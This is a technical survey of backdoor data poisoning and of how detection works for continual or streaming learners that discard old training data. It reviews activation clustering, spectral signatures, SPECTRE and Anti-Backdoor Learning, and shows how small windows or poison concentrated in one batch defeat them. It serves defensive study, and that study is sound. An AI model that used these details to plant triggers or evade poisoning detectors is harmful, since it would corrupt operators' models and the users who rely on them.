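# Detecting backdoor poisoning when a streaming learner does not keep its past data

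## What is a backdoor, and what does a streaming learner keep?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a machine-learning model learns during training and shows only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model behaves as its developers expect. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding a small number of altered samples to the training data, which is a form of data poisoning.

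Many defences search the complete training set for samples that stand out, delete them and retrain the model. This works only if the training set still exists. Some models instead learn from a stream of data that arrives in portions. The model trains on each portion, and the operator then discards that portion. A continual learner is a model meant to keep learning this way without losing what it learned earlier. If someone discovers a backdoor in such a model months later, the operator may already have discarded the samples that caused it.

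### How a backdoor works

Gu and colleagues proposed the first backdoor poisoning attack, BadNets, in 2017, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The attacker adds a small patch to some of the training images and changes their labels to one the attacker chooses, called the target label. The classifier learns to associate the patch with the target label and then gives that label to any later image with the patch, whatever else the image shows.

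Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020), in *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*, tested a backdoor on a classifier whose training images arrived in blocks, or tasks. The classifier, a small network with two hidden layers, learned to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images 28 pixels wide. The first of the five tasks was clean. The other four showed the same digits with the pixels shuffled, and 1% of their training images were poisoned with a small grey square in the corner and the label "0".

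The outcome of such an attack is measured by clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs without a trigger that the model classifies correctly. ASR is the share of test inputs with a trigger that receive the target label. In the digit experiment, clean accuracy on the first task was 97.8% without poisoning and 98.0% with it, so a developer monitoring only clean accuracy would not have noticed the attack. When Umer and colleagues put the square on half of the first task's test images, accuracy over the whole test set fell to 68.6%. If accuracy on the unchanged half stayed at 98%, the network classified only about 39% of the triggered images correctly.

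That 39% does not translate directly into an ASR. If the network classifies a triggered 4 as a 7, that is an error but not a success for the attacker, and a genuine 0 with a square on it counts as correct whether or not the backdoor works. It therefore makes sense to compute ASR only on images whose true class is not the target. It also makes sense to read the two measures together, since a defence could bring ASR close to zero by ruining the classifier.

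Other attacks differ from the grey square in ways that affect detection. Some triggers vary from one image to the next, which *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) explains as a response to defences that had become good at reconstructing a single fixed pattern. Triggers can also be physical objects, such as sunglasses worn in front of a face-recognition camera, or words in a text. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned samples keep labels that fit their content, so a person comparing image and label finds no mismatch. Vassilev and colleagues note that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples but make a more realistic assumption, because attackers often cannot control the labels. For example, anyone can submit a file to a malware-sharing platform, but antivirus software assigns the label.

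### Poisoning that only lowers accuracy

Not all poisoning creates a backdoor. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) separates backdoors from two other kinds of attack. Indiscriminate poisoning, which NIST calls availability poisoning, damages the model's overall performance. Targeted poisoning changes the output for a few inputs the attacker chose in advance and needs no trigger at test time.

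Indiscriminate poisoning is usually the easiest kind to notice because, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, it causes a large drop in the standard performance metrics, which most developers already monitor. A backdoor leaves those metrics nearly unchanged.

Some of the evidence on continual learners concerns the first kind. Pawlak and colleagues poisoned one task in a sequence by applying image corruptions such as blur, without false labels or a trigger. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs, the corruption also harmed the classes of earlier and later tasks. In ordinary training, with all classes present at once, the same corruption did not affect the other classes. Pawlak and colleagues also propose a detector for poisoned tasks, but detecting a disturbance this large does not show that it would detect a backdoor, which can enter through a handful of samples and leave the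 rest of the task unchanged.

### What the attacker and the defender control

In the usual threat model, the attacker controls part of the incoming data and nothing else. The defender controls training, so they can reject samples, save copies of the model or skip a task. Once the model is in use, the attacker must also be able to submit an input with the trigger.

Published experiments make different assumptions within this threat model. Umer and colleagues let the attacker alter data in several tasks but not access the model's weights. Pawlak and colleagues give the attacker access to a single task, with no knowledge of the tasks before or after it. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a small fraction of each task is poisoned and that the defender knows which classes the current task may contain. *Persistent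 Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (Guo, Kumar and Tourani, 2024) studies two stronger attackers, one who tampers with the code that computes the training loss and one who controls the training of an entire task. Neither fits the threat model above, so the results are better read as a warning about compromised code and suppliers than as a measure of what poisoned data can do.

In a stream, the share of data that is poisoned also depends on whether it is measured over the whole stream, one task or one batch. Suppose 100,000 images arrive in ten equal tasks, and one contributor poisons 100 images in the fourth. Those images are 0.1% of the stream and 1% of their task. If they all arrive in one batch of 200, they are half of that batch. Pawlak and colleagues point out that a single data provider could hardly poison most of a large fixed data set, but could poison most of one small task.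 Many standard defences assume that a large majority of samples are clean, which can be false within a task or batch even when it is true across the whole stream.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Even without an attacker, a neural network that trains on new data overwrites weights it relied on for old data, and its performance on the old data can collapse. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Streaming learners have four common ways to limit it, and each leaves a defender something different to work with.

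The first is to penalise changes to important weights. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the method in the digit experiment, minimises

loss on the current task + λ Σᵢ Iᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its value at the end of the previous task, Iᵢ is an estimate of how much the previous task depended on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. EWC takes Iᵢ from the squared derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. It needs the old weights and one importance value for each of them, but no old data.

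A second approach is to store some past samples in a replay buffer and mix them into later training. Averaged gradient episodic memory (A-GEM) takes this approach and also uses the stored samples to constrain new updates. A third is to train a generative model alongside the classifier and replay its imitations of past data, as deep generative replay does. A fourth is to add a new module for each task and freeze the earlier ones, so that later training cannot overwrite them.

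All four aim to preserve what the model has learned, and Lin and colleagues observe that this can include a backdoor.

### Why operators discard data

One reason not to keep past data is its volume. Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit in the code editor Cursor, handles over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025). Cursor trains Tab on which suggestions users accept and which they reject. Rolling out a new version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor has since extended the approach to Composer, its coding agent. The post *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes cycles that each draw on billions of tokens of user interactions and can yield a new version as often as every five hours.

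Jain explains that this kind of training needs samples from the version of the model being updated, so each update makes the previous batch stale. Neither post states how long Cursor keeps the interactions afterwards, so the two systems are evidence of fast updating on streamed data, but not of deletion. Cursor tests each new Composer version for regressions before release, but a backdoor is designed not to show up as a regression unless the tests happen to contain the trigger.

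Privacy promises are a second reason, and in this case the operator may never hold the data at all. Gboard, Google's keyboard app, uses federated learning, in which users' devices do the training and raw data such as typing content stays on each device (*Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, 2023). *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that all of Gboard's production language models trained on user data now combine federated learning with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit how much any one person's data can influence the result.

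The law also limits how long an operator may keep data. Article 5(1)(e) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), the storage-limitation rule, allows personal data to be kept in identifiable form for "no longer than is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. Longer storage is lawful only for archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, or statistics, and requires safeguards. The regulation sets no fixed periods, as the Irish Data Protection Commission's *How long should personal data be held* explains, but the operator must delete the data once the purpose has ended and nobody needs it any longer. In Luxembourg, the CNPD's *The principle of retention limitation* cites a recital of the regulation under which retention should be kept to a strict minimum, with time limits for erasure or periodic review.

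This constraint does not cover data that identifies nobody, and it does not require deletion as soon as a training step ends. An operator might argue that checking for poisoned samples is itself a purpose that justifies keeping the data for a while. The operator would have to show this, since Article 5(2) requires whoever controls the data to be able to demonstrate compliance.

### Five cases of access to data

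What a defender can do depends largely on which data is still available when the check takes place. The literature covers five situations.

In the simplest case, the model trains on a stream but the operator keeps every sample. A defender can then compare all the samples of a class, remove the suspicious ones and retrain from the start. Whole-set defences assume this case, and it is the baseline for the other four.

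In the next setting, the defender has access only to the current task's data. Lin and colleagues formally define this to mean that while the model learns task i, the defender has the data set Dᵢ but not D₁ to Dᵢ₋₁. The defender can still compare samples within a task. The learner can also keep much besides data from earlier tasks. Lin and colleagues' system includes a large pretrained network with fixed weights, which computes features (the vectors that represent each input). It also includes a frozen module for each earlier task and class prototypes, which are representative feature vectors for each class. Pawlak and colleagues save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, before each task. A learner that uses EWC keeps its old weights and importance values.

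The third case is a single pass over small windows. The learner holds perhaps a few hundred samples at a time, trains on them once and moves on. With 1% poisoning, a window of 200 digits contains two grey squares on average, among roughly twenty images of each digit. This leaves very little to compare. The method of Lin and colleagues, for example, splits a class into clean and suspicious groups only if it has at least ten samples. After each window, the learner still has its weights and any checkpoints. It can also keep running statistics, such as the count, mean and covariance of the features in each class, and update them with every window without storing a sample. A window that is small relative to its stream can still be large, as with one Composer cycle, which contains billions of tokens.

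A learner with a replay buffer has the current data plus a limited selection of old samples. Umer and colleagues consider this a violation of the strict rule that earlier data is no longer available, and a privacy promise may forbid it. If the learner does have a buffer, the defender can inspect some original samples from earlier tasks as well as the weights and checkpoints. If any of the buffered samples are poisoned, the learner keeps training on them.

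In the last case, the data never reaches the defender. A server sends the current model to many clients, each client trains it on local data and returns an update, and the server combines the updates into a new model. *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning* (Hartmann and Kairouz, 2023) describes these updates as focused and intended for immediate aggregation. The server has the shared model, any earlier versions it has saved and, in the simplest version of the system, each client's update. Under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, the server can recover only the sum of the updates, so the defender cannot examine any one client's update. A malicious client runs its own training, so it can alter its update directly as well as poison the data behind it. The defender controls only how the server combines what it receives.

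## How do defences that inspect the whole training set work?

Activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and Anti-Backdoor Learning are whole-set defences published between 2018 and 2021. All four begin by training a network on the untrusted data, including any poisoned samples. The first three then look for suspicious samples, delete them and train again. Anti-Backdoor Learning instead corrects the network within a single training run.

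### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, start from the observation that a backdoored network can give two images the same label for different reasons. Suppose an attacker adds pictures of stop signs with a sticker to the training data and labels them as speed limits. The network recognises a genuine speed-limit sign by its usual features, but classifies the altered stop sign as a speed limit by the features of a stop sign plus the sticker. The values inside the network therefore differ even though the output is the same.

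To find this difference, the defender trains the network, runs every training sample through it and records the values in the last hidden layer as a feature vector. The defender then groups these by label and uses independent component analysis to reduce each group's vectors to about ten dimensions, because distances are less informative in very high dimensions. Finally, the defender splits each group in two with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

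K-means returns two clusters whether or not a class contains poison, so the defender must still decide whether either is suspicious. The quickest check is to compare their sizes. In the 2018 experiments, clean classes split no more unevenly than 70/30, while the digit classes with 15% poison split 85/15. A second check, the silhouette score, measures how well two clusters fit the data. Chen and colleagues had the most success with a slower check, in which the defender trains a new network without the suspicious cluster and uses it to classify the removed samples. If the network gives most of them their original label, the cluster is probably clean. If it assigns most of them to one other class, the attacker probably took them from that class.

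The defender can then delete the poisoned cluster and retrain from scratch. Chen and colleagues also tried a faster repair, in which the defender corrects the labels of the poisoned samples and continues training on them. On a version of the MNIST digits with 33% poison, this took 14 epochs (passes over the data), compared with 80 for full retraining.

In the original tests with 10% of each MNIST class poisoned, the method correctly sorted 99.97% of samples into poisoned and clean. It sorted only 58.6% correctly when it clustered the raw pixels instead of the features.

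### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for one direction in feature space along which the poisoned samples stand out. The defender needs the full training set, a network trained on it and an upper bound ε on the number of poisoned samples. For each class, with samples x₁ to xₙ and feature vectors R(x₁) to R(xₙ), the procedure is as follows:

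1. Compute the mean feature vector R̄ of the class.
2. Subtract R̄ from every feature vector and stack the results as the rows of a matrix M.
3. Find the top right singular vector v of M, which is the direction in which the centred features vary most.
4. Give each sample the score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².
5. Delete the 1.5ε samples with the highest scores.

After doing this for every class, the defender retrains the network from a random starting point.

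The score works when the poisoned samples have a different average from the clean ones. Let p be the poisoned share of the class, and let Δ be the difference between the two means. The covariance of the mixed class is then

Σ = (1 − p)Σ_clean + pΣ_poison + p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ

The last term adds variance along Δ. If this term is large enough, v points roughly along Δ and the poisoned samples receive high scores. Tran and colleagues prove that the two groups separate if ‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/p, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. With 5% poison, the two means must be about 11σ apart to meet this condition. With 1%, they must be about 24σ apart, which explains why a smaller group of poisoned samples is harder to find. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants.

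The original experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. In one experiment, 500 poisoned images labelled "bird" produced an attack success rate (ASR) of 89.8%. The defence removed all but seven of the poisoned images, and retraining brought the ASR down to 1.5%, close to the 1.2% of a network trained on clean data. With 250 poisoned images, the defence missed 57, but the ASR still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%.

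The removal rule deletes many clean images. The defender does not know which class the attacker chose, so a bound of 500 poisoned images means deleting 750 images from each of the ten classes, or 7,500 in total.

### SPECTRE

In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found attacks that spectral signatures miss. They changed one pixel in pictures of trucks and labelled them as deer. With 500 such images in CIFAR-10, spectral signatures reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 94.2% to 0.4%. With 250 images, they reduced it only from 89.0% to 88.0%. Tran and colleagues had almost eliminated attacks of that size with other classes and triggers, so the number of poisoned samples alone does not determine whether the method works.

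Clean images of a class also differ from one another, so v, the direction of largest variation in the class, may have nothing to do with the attack. The poisoned images may stand out clearly along another direction, in which clean images vary little, but the method does not check that direction.

SPECTRE therefore rescales the features so that clean samples vary equally in all directions, a step called whitening. This requires the covariance of the clean samples, but the defender has only a mixture of clean and poisoned ones. Hayase and colleagues therefore use a robust estimator, which limits how far a minority of outliers can distort the result. With the mixture's ordinary covariance, whitening would shrink the direction that separates the poisoned samples too much, because those samples add variance along it. The mixture would then have the same variance in every direction, and that direction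 would not stand out.

In a pixel attack with 125 poisoned images, the defence found none of them without whitening, 51 when it whitened with the ordinary covariance, and 124 when it whitened with the robust estimate.

Robust estimation needs many samples. The known guarantee requires a number on the order of d²/p² for features with d dimensions. In these experiments, d was 4,096 and each class had 5,000 clean images, far too few. SPECTRE therefore first projects the features onto their top k singular directions. It then estimates the clean mean and covariance, whitens the features and gives each sample the score

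τᵢ = h̃ᵢᵀQh̃ᵢ / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1))

where h̃ᵢ is the whitened feature vector, Σ̃ is the covariance of all the whitened vectors, I is the identity matrix and Tr(Q) is the sum of the diagonal entries of Q. The parameter α determines how much the score emphasises the directions with the most variance. At α = 0, all directions count equally and the score is the squared length of the vector divided by k. As α grows, the score approaches the squared projection on the top direction, as in spectral signatures. Hayase and colleagues set α to 4 throughout.

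No single k worked for every attack, since one needed k to be 55 or less and another needed at least 85. SPECTRE therefore tries a range of values for every class and picks the class and k with the highest average score. The chosen class is the likely target label. The defender then deletes 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned samples from that class and retrains.

In 2021, Hayase and colleagues tested SPECTRE against nine versions of the pixel attack. It reduced the attack success rate to 0.2% or less in all nine, with clean accuracy around 93%. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* later used SPECTRE to filter out malicious clients.

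### Anti-Backdoor Learning

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (ABL; Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) uses the training loss, a measure of how wrong the network's output is for a sample, instead of comparing features. In experiments that poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks, the network always learned the poisoned images faster than the clean ones. For six of the nine attacks, the average loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. This is plausible, since a fixed patch is easier to learn than the appearance of a cat.

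Li and colleagues found that deleting every sample with a low loss after a few epochs does not work well as a defence. Some poisoned samples still have a high loss at that point, and certain attacks succeed with as few as 50 poisoned samples. If the defender waits longer, many clean samples have a low loss too.

ABL widens the gap artificially. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, it minimises

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ

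where ℓ is the loss on a sample and γ is a threshold, set to 0.5. Once the loss on a sample falls below γ, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. Clean samples therefore hover around the threshold, while the loss on poisoned samples drops too quickly for the correction to hold it there. After epoch 20, ABL isolates the 1% of samples with the lowest loss. For the other 80 epochs, it minimises

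(average loss on the remaining samples) − (average loss on the isolated samples)

The network keeps learning from the remaining samples and unlearns the isolated ones. Most of the poisoned samples may still be among those it keeps learning from. The method can work anyway because poisoned samples usually share one trigger and one target label, so breaking the association between trigger and label on a few samples weakens it for all of them.

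In the original CIFAR-10 tests, ABL reduced the average success rate of ten attacks from 97.7% to 7.7%, and average clean accuracy rose from 83.6% to 84.8%. One of the attacks, which combines features of several classes, still succeeded 29.8% of the time.

### Four requirements

These methods differ in their statistics, but they need much the same things from the defender's data and training process.

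These defences need many samples at once. The finite-sample version of the result by Tran and colleagues requires on the order of d log n / p samples in each class, and SPECTRE needs even more for its covariance estimate. Activation clustering needs enough samples for two clusters to be meaningful. ABL does not work class by class, but it also needs a large and mostly clean collection for the lowest 1% of losses to be informative.

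These defences also need a network that has already learned from the poison. Tran and colleagues could not detect poisoned images from their pixels, and Chen and colleagues had little success clustering them that way. Poisoned samples stand apart only after training, which amplifies the trigger because it helps to predict the label. Similarly, Li and colleagues note that low loss identifies a poisoned sample only once the network has learned it. The defender therefore has to train a backdoored model to find the backdoor, which is acceptable if nobody uses that model before the repair.

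These defences generally need the poisoned examples to be a minority of the training set. The theory behind spectral signatures assumes that less than half the data is poisoned, and two of the three checks in activation clustering treat the smaller cluster as suspicious. ABL tolerates a larger share. With half of CIFAR-10 poisoned, it still reduced the attack success r

 of four attacks to between 5% and 27%, but with 70% poisoned, two of them still succeeded more than 60% of the time. Spectral signatures can also fail when very few examples are poisoned. In one-pixel experiments by Hayase and colleagues, the attack worked and the defence failed when roughly 64 to 256 images were poisoned.

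Finally, the defender must be able to delete samples and retrain. Deleting samples does not remove a backdoor that the network has already learned, and retraining requires all the other samples. The faster repair in activation clustering and the unlearning in ABL avoid retraining from scratch, but both require the poisoned samples. ABL also continues to train on the rest of the data for 80 epochs, which a streaming learner cannot do with data it has discarded.

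### What recent evaluations found

The original results came from small data sets and mostly simple triggers, which is typical according to *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 183 papers on backdoor defences. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Only about 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it.

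Abad and colleagues also ran over 3,000 experiments with a selection of defences, five attacks and four network architectures. They tested spectral signatures and ABL, but not activation clustering or SPECTRE. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they obtained these averages for spectral signatures:

| Share of training set poisoned | ASR after the defence | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 41.4% | 53.6% |
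| 1% | 63.5% | 57.9% |
| 5% | 79.6% | 55.0% |
| 20% | 95.3% | 46.5% |

The defence did worse as the poison increased, even though a larger poisoned group should leave a stronger signature. Class size may explain part of this, since CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. If an attacker takes images from other classes and gives them all one target label, poisoning 1% of the training set puts 500 poisoned images next to 500 clean ones. At 5%, there are 2,500 poisoned images and the clean ones are the minority. The higher rates therefore test the method outside the conditions it was designed for, but an ASR of 41.4% at the lowest rate is still high.

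ABL had a different weakness, a loss of clean accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-100, its average clean accuracy fell from 79.9% without an attack to 17.9% when 20% of the training set was poisoned. Abad and colleagues also list it among the defences that severely reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K. Metasift was the only defence they tested that kept both a low ASR and a useful classifier at that scale.

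These numbers may be too pessimistic. Abad and colleagues used the default settings from each method's published code, and they acknowledge that this probably understates what several defences could achieve. But a defender who does not know the attack has no obvious way to choose better settings. When Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, the ASR varied considerably between runs for more than half of the defences.

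Activation clustering and SPECTRE appear in an earlier comparison. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, tested both on CIFAR-10, along with spectral signatures. They measured accuracy on test images with the trigger, so a high number means that the backdoor failed. The networks classified about 87% of clean images correctly, which is roughly the best a defence could hope for. Four of their eight settings show how much the outcome depends on the attack:

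| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels, 1.5% poisoned (first attack) | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 20.2% |
| False labels, 1.5% poisoned (second attack) | 49.6% | 48.9% | 78.2% | 45.3% |
| Clean labels, 1.5% poisoned | 75.6% | 82.8% | 85.4% | 80.7% |
| Clean labels, 5% poisoned | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 51.2% |

SPECTRE made almost no difference in the first row, although Hayase and colleagues had reported near-complete success on the same data set. Khaddaj and colleagues used different networks and attacks from Hayase's group. They were also proposing a competing method, but they ran SPECTRE from its published code.

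Other tests gave similar results. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on poisoned images with correct labels and no visible trigger. The defender knew which class was poisoned and could flag 135 images to find the 100 poisoned ones. For most pairs of classes, none of the flagged images was poisoned. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE on data sets condensed into a few synthetic samples. SPECTRE separated the poisoned samples well in some tests on SVHN, a set of house-number images, but not on CIFAR-10. However, SPECTRE was not designed for condensed data sets, which are an unusual case.

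Researchers still study these methods. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) examines spectral signatures for models that process program code. Every attack it tested reached an attack success rate of 100%, even with 1% of the data poisoned. But a defender who has the whole training set still cannot assume that a defence that inspects it will work.

### A backdoor or an ordinary feature?

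Khaddaj and colleagues argue that the problem is more basic than the weaknesses of particular methods. Most defences treat poisoned samples as outliers and borrow tools from robust statistics. Those tools can separate good data from bad by assuming something about the good data, such as that it roughly follows a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of natural images. Without one, they argue, a trigger can't be distinguished from features that occur naturally in the data.

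They support this with two examples from ImageNet. In the first, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some training pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. The trained network then tended to classify other images containing a hat as cats. This is a working backdoor, but a cat with a hat is a plausible picture with a correct label, so it is not clear that a detector should flag it.

In the second example, nobody altered the training data. Adding a tennis ball to an image can make an ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", whatever else the image shows. Khaddaj and colleagues also cite earlier work in which antlers made CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to predict "deer". An attacker could exploit these associations just like a planted trigger, but there are no poisoned samples to find.

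*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) provides some experimental support. It examined backdoors that arise in networks trained without poisoning, and applied the silhouette score from activation clustering to sets of images with and without their triggers. The scores overlapped, and many of the clean sets scored higher than the sets with triggers.

None of this proves that detection is impossible in practice. The examples show that the data alone does not settle what counts as a backdoor, so every defence has to add an assumption. Khaddaj and colleagues identify several:

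- Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE assume that poisoned and clean samples separate in feature space. An attacker who knows this can design poisoned samples that do not.
- Some defences assume that the trigger is small or has a certain shape. The hat violates this.
- Others assume that training on poisoned samples does not improve accuracy on clean ones. Clean-label attacks can violate this, because their samples still contain useful information about the class.
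- Defences with formal guarantees assume that the network can learn the task from features shared by many samples. Real data sets also contain rare features that matter for accuracy.

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) assumes that the network learns the trigger faster than ordinary features. Li and colleagues found it less effective against triggers that blend into the background of an image, and they suspect this is because clean images contain similar patterns.

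Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, namely that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data set. To define strength, let g(k) be the network's average performance on samples with a given feature when exactly k training samples have that feature. The strength of the feature at k is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more such sample changes the result. A successful backdoor must have a high strength at some k, because the network ignores the trigger without poisoned samples and obeys it with enough of them. If some natural feature were stronger, Khaddaj and colleagues reason, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to prefer the planted one.

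The method built on this assumption did well in Khaddaj and colleagues' tests, with 83% to 85% accuracy on triggered images in all eight settings. To estimate the strengths, however, they trained 100,000 networks for each setting, each usually on a random half of CIFAR-10. The method also deletes a fixed share of the highest-scoring samples, usually 10%, so it would delete clean ones if there were no attack. Those could well be samples of something rare, such as their example of an unusual dog breed, for which one more picture quickly improves accuracy.

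A defender can also use knowledge from outside the data. Chen and colleagues suggest that a person look at the images in each suspicious cluster before deleting anything. Anyone who knows what a stop sign looks like will notice a cluster of stop signs labelled as speed limits. They would probably see nothing wrong with a cluster of cats in hats, unless they also knew that all the pictures came from one contributor.

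## What stops working when earlier data is discarded?

Defences that examine the whole training set need many samples at once, with only a minority of them poisoned. They also need a network that has already learned the trigger, and the option to delete samples and retrain. A learner that discards its data loses some or all of these conditions, depending on how much data it can hold at once.

### Too few samples in a window

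The spectral-signatures method finds the direction in which a class's features vary most. In a small sample, features vary strongly in some directions by chance, so the variation from poisoned examples may not stand out.

Consider an idealised example. A network computes 512 features for each input, and the clean samples of one class have a variance of 1 in every direction (their covariance is the identity matrix). Poisoned samples make up 5% of the class, and their mean lies 3 standard deviations from the clean mean. They add a variance of

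0.05 × 0.95 × 3² ≈ 0.43

along the line between the two means. The true variance is therefore 1.43 in that direction and 1 in all directions at right angles to it.

The defender has to estimate these true values from n samples. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, showed that in d dimensions, extra variance in one direction is visible in such an estimate only if it exceeds √(d/n). Otherwise, the largest variance in the sample is about the same as it would be without any poison.

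For the 5,000 training images in a CIFAR-10 class, the threshold is 0.32, so the added 0.43 is visible. For a window of 500 images from the same class, the threshold is 1.01 and the poison is invisible. The defender needs about 2,800 samples before it begins to show. The formulas also give the approximate largest variance that the defender would measure:

| Samples of the class | Threshold | Largest variance, no poison | Largest variance, 5% poison |
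|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.01 | 4.05 | 4.05 |
| 2,800 | 0.43 | 2.04 | 2.04 |
| 5,000 | 0.32 | 1.74 | 1.77 |
| 50,000 | 0.10 | 1.21 | 1.46 |

Even with 5,000 samples, the difference is small, and detecting it is easier than finding the poisoned samples. A defender who knew the exact direction and deleted the 375 highest-scoring samples (1.5 times the number of poisoned ones) would still remove only about 190 of the 250 poisoned samples.

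The threshold is a rough guide for real features. Baik and colleagues proved it for complex-valued Gaussian data with at least as many samples as dimensions. A window of 500 samples in 512 dimensions does not quite meet that condition, but a window of 512 would have almost the same threshold. Baik and colleagues conjectured that the threshold also holds for real-valued data, and Bloemendal and Virág (2010) proved this for one unusual direction, as in this example, in *Limits of spiked random matrices I*. However, neither the features of a real network nor a mixture of clean and poisoned samples is exactly Gaussian.

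The number of samples a defender needs also depends on the attack. With 1% poison instead of 5%, detecting the same shift of 3 standard deviations would take about 64,000 samples of the class. A stronger trigger is easier to detect. At 5% poison, a shift of 4.6 standard deviations would be visible even in the window of 500 samples, while a shift of 2.6 would be visible in the full class.

All 500 samples in this window belong to one class. If the window came from a stream with ten equally common classes, it would hold only about 50 of each, and the shift would have to exceed 8 standard deviations. Replay buffers also hold few samples of each class. In one set of experiments, Pawlak and colleagues gave the learner a buffer of 2,000 images, an average of 20 for each of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100.

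Tests that use other structure in the data may do better. For example, if the poisoned samples have nearly identical features, a defender could find them by searching for samples that are unusually close together. Using fewer dimensions also helps. In ten dimensions, the same formula gives a minimum of about 55 samples, though it is less accurate for so few dimensions. But those ten dimensions must include the direction of the shift, and the window alone has too few samples to identify them.

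SPECTRE first projects the features onto the directions with the most variance, and in a small window, chance largely determines which directions those are. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* proves that a filter based on SPECTRE works under certain conditions, one of which is a sample size on the order of d²/α³, where α is the poisoned share. Halving the share therefore multiplies the required sample size by eight. SPECTRE has worked with far fewer samples in practice, but a small window falls even further short of the sample size in the proof.

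Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) isolates the 1% of samples with the lowest loss, which is five samples in a window of 500.

A learner could avoid some of these problems by combining statistics from many windows, which increases n without storing any samples.

### When the poisoned samples are not a minority

Now suppose all 250 poisoned samples arrive in the same window of 500, perhaps because one contributor uploaded them together. They add a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 × 3² = 2.25, well above the threshold of 1.01. The defender can see that the window contains two groups but can no longer tell from their sizes which one is poisoned.

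The scores do not reliably identify the poisoned samples either. In spectral signatures, a sample's score depends on its distance from the class mean along the chosen direction. If the clean and poisoned groups are the same size, the mean lies halfway between them, 1.5 standard deviations from each, so their samples receive similar scores. If 300 of 500 samples are poisoned, the mean is 1.8 standard deviations from the clean group and 1.2 from the poisoned one, so the defence would mostly delete clean data. Activation clustering would also flag the clean samples if it treated the smaller cluster as suspicious.

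An operator who has the whole data set can shuffle it to spread each contributor's samples evenly, but a streaming learner can shuffle only the samples it holds. The operator could also limit how much of a window may come from any one contributor, but an attacker with many accounts could get around this limit.

Pawlak and colleagues argue that an attacker could poison a small task entirely. In their CIFAR-100 experiments, the poisoned task had ten classes and so contained a tenth of the training images. Poisoning all of them would leave 90% of the complete data set clean, but a defence that compares samples only within the task would have no clean ones to use.

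The image corruption in those experiments worked well only when it affected nearly all the images of a class. A backdoor needs far fewer samples, so an attacker would usually have no reason to poison a whole task except to defeat this kind of defence. Putting the trigger in every training image of a class may also keep the network from learning to recognise the class without it. Similarly, when Pawlak and colleagues corrupted one of the two classes in a task, the network almost never assigned clean images to that class by the end of training. A defender with clean test images would notice this.

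Activation clustering has one check that does not depend on cluster size, which is to train a network without the suspicious cluster and see how it labels the removed samples. But if all the genuine stop signs in the road-sign example arrived in an earlier task, a network trained only on the current task has no stop signs to learn from. A copy of the model from before the current task might still recognise them, as long as nobody poisoned the earlier data too.

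### Contaminated validation data

Developers usually set aside some data to check how well a model has learned. Pawlak and colleagues point out that in a stream, this validation data normally comes from the same task as the training data. If an attacker has poisoned the task, the validation set contains poison too.

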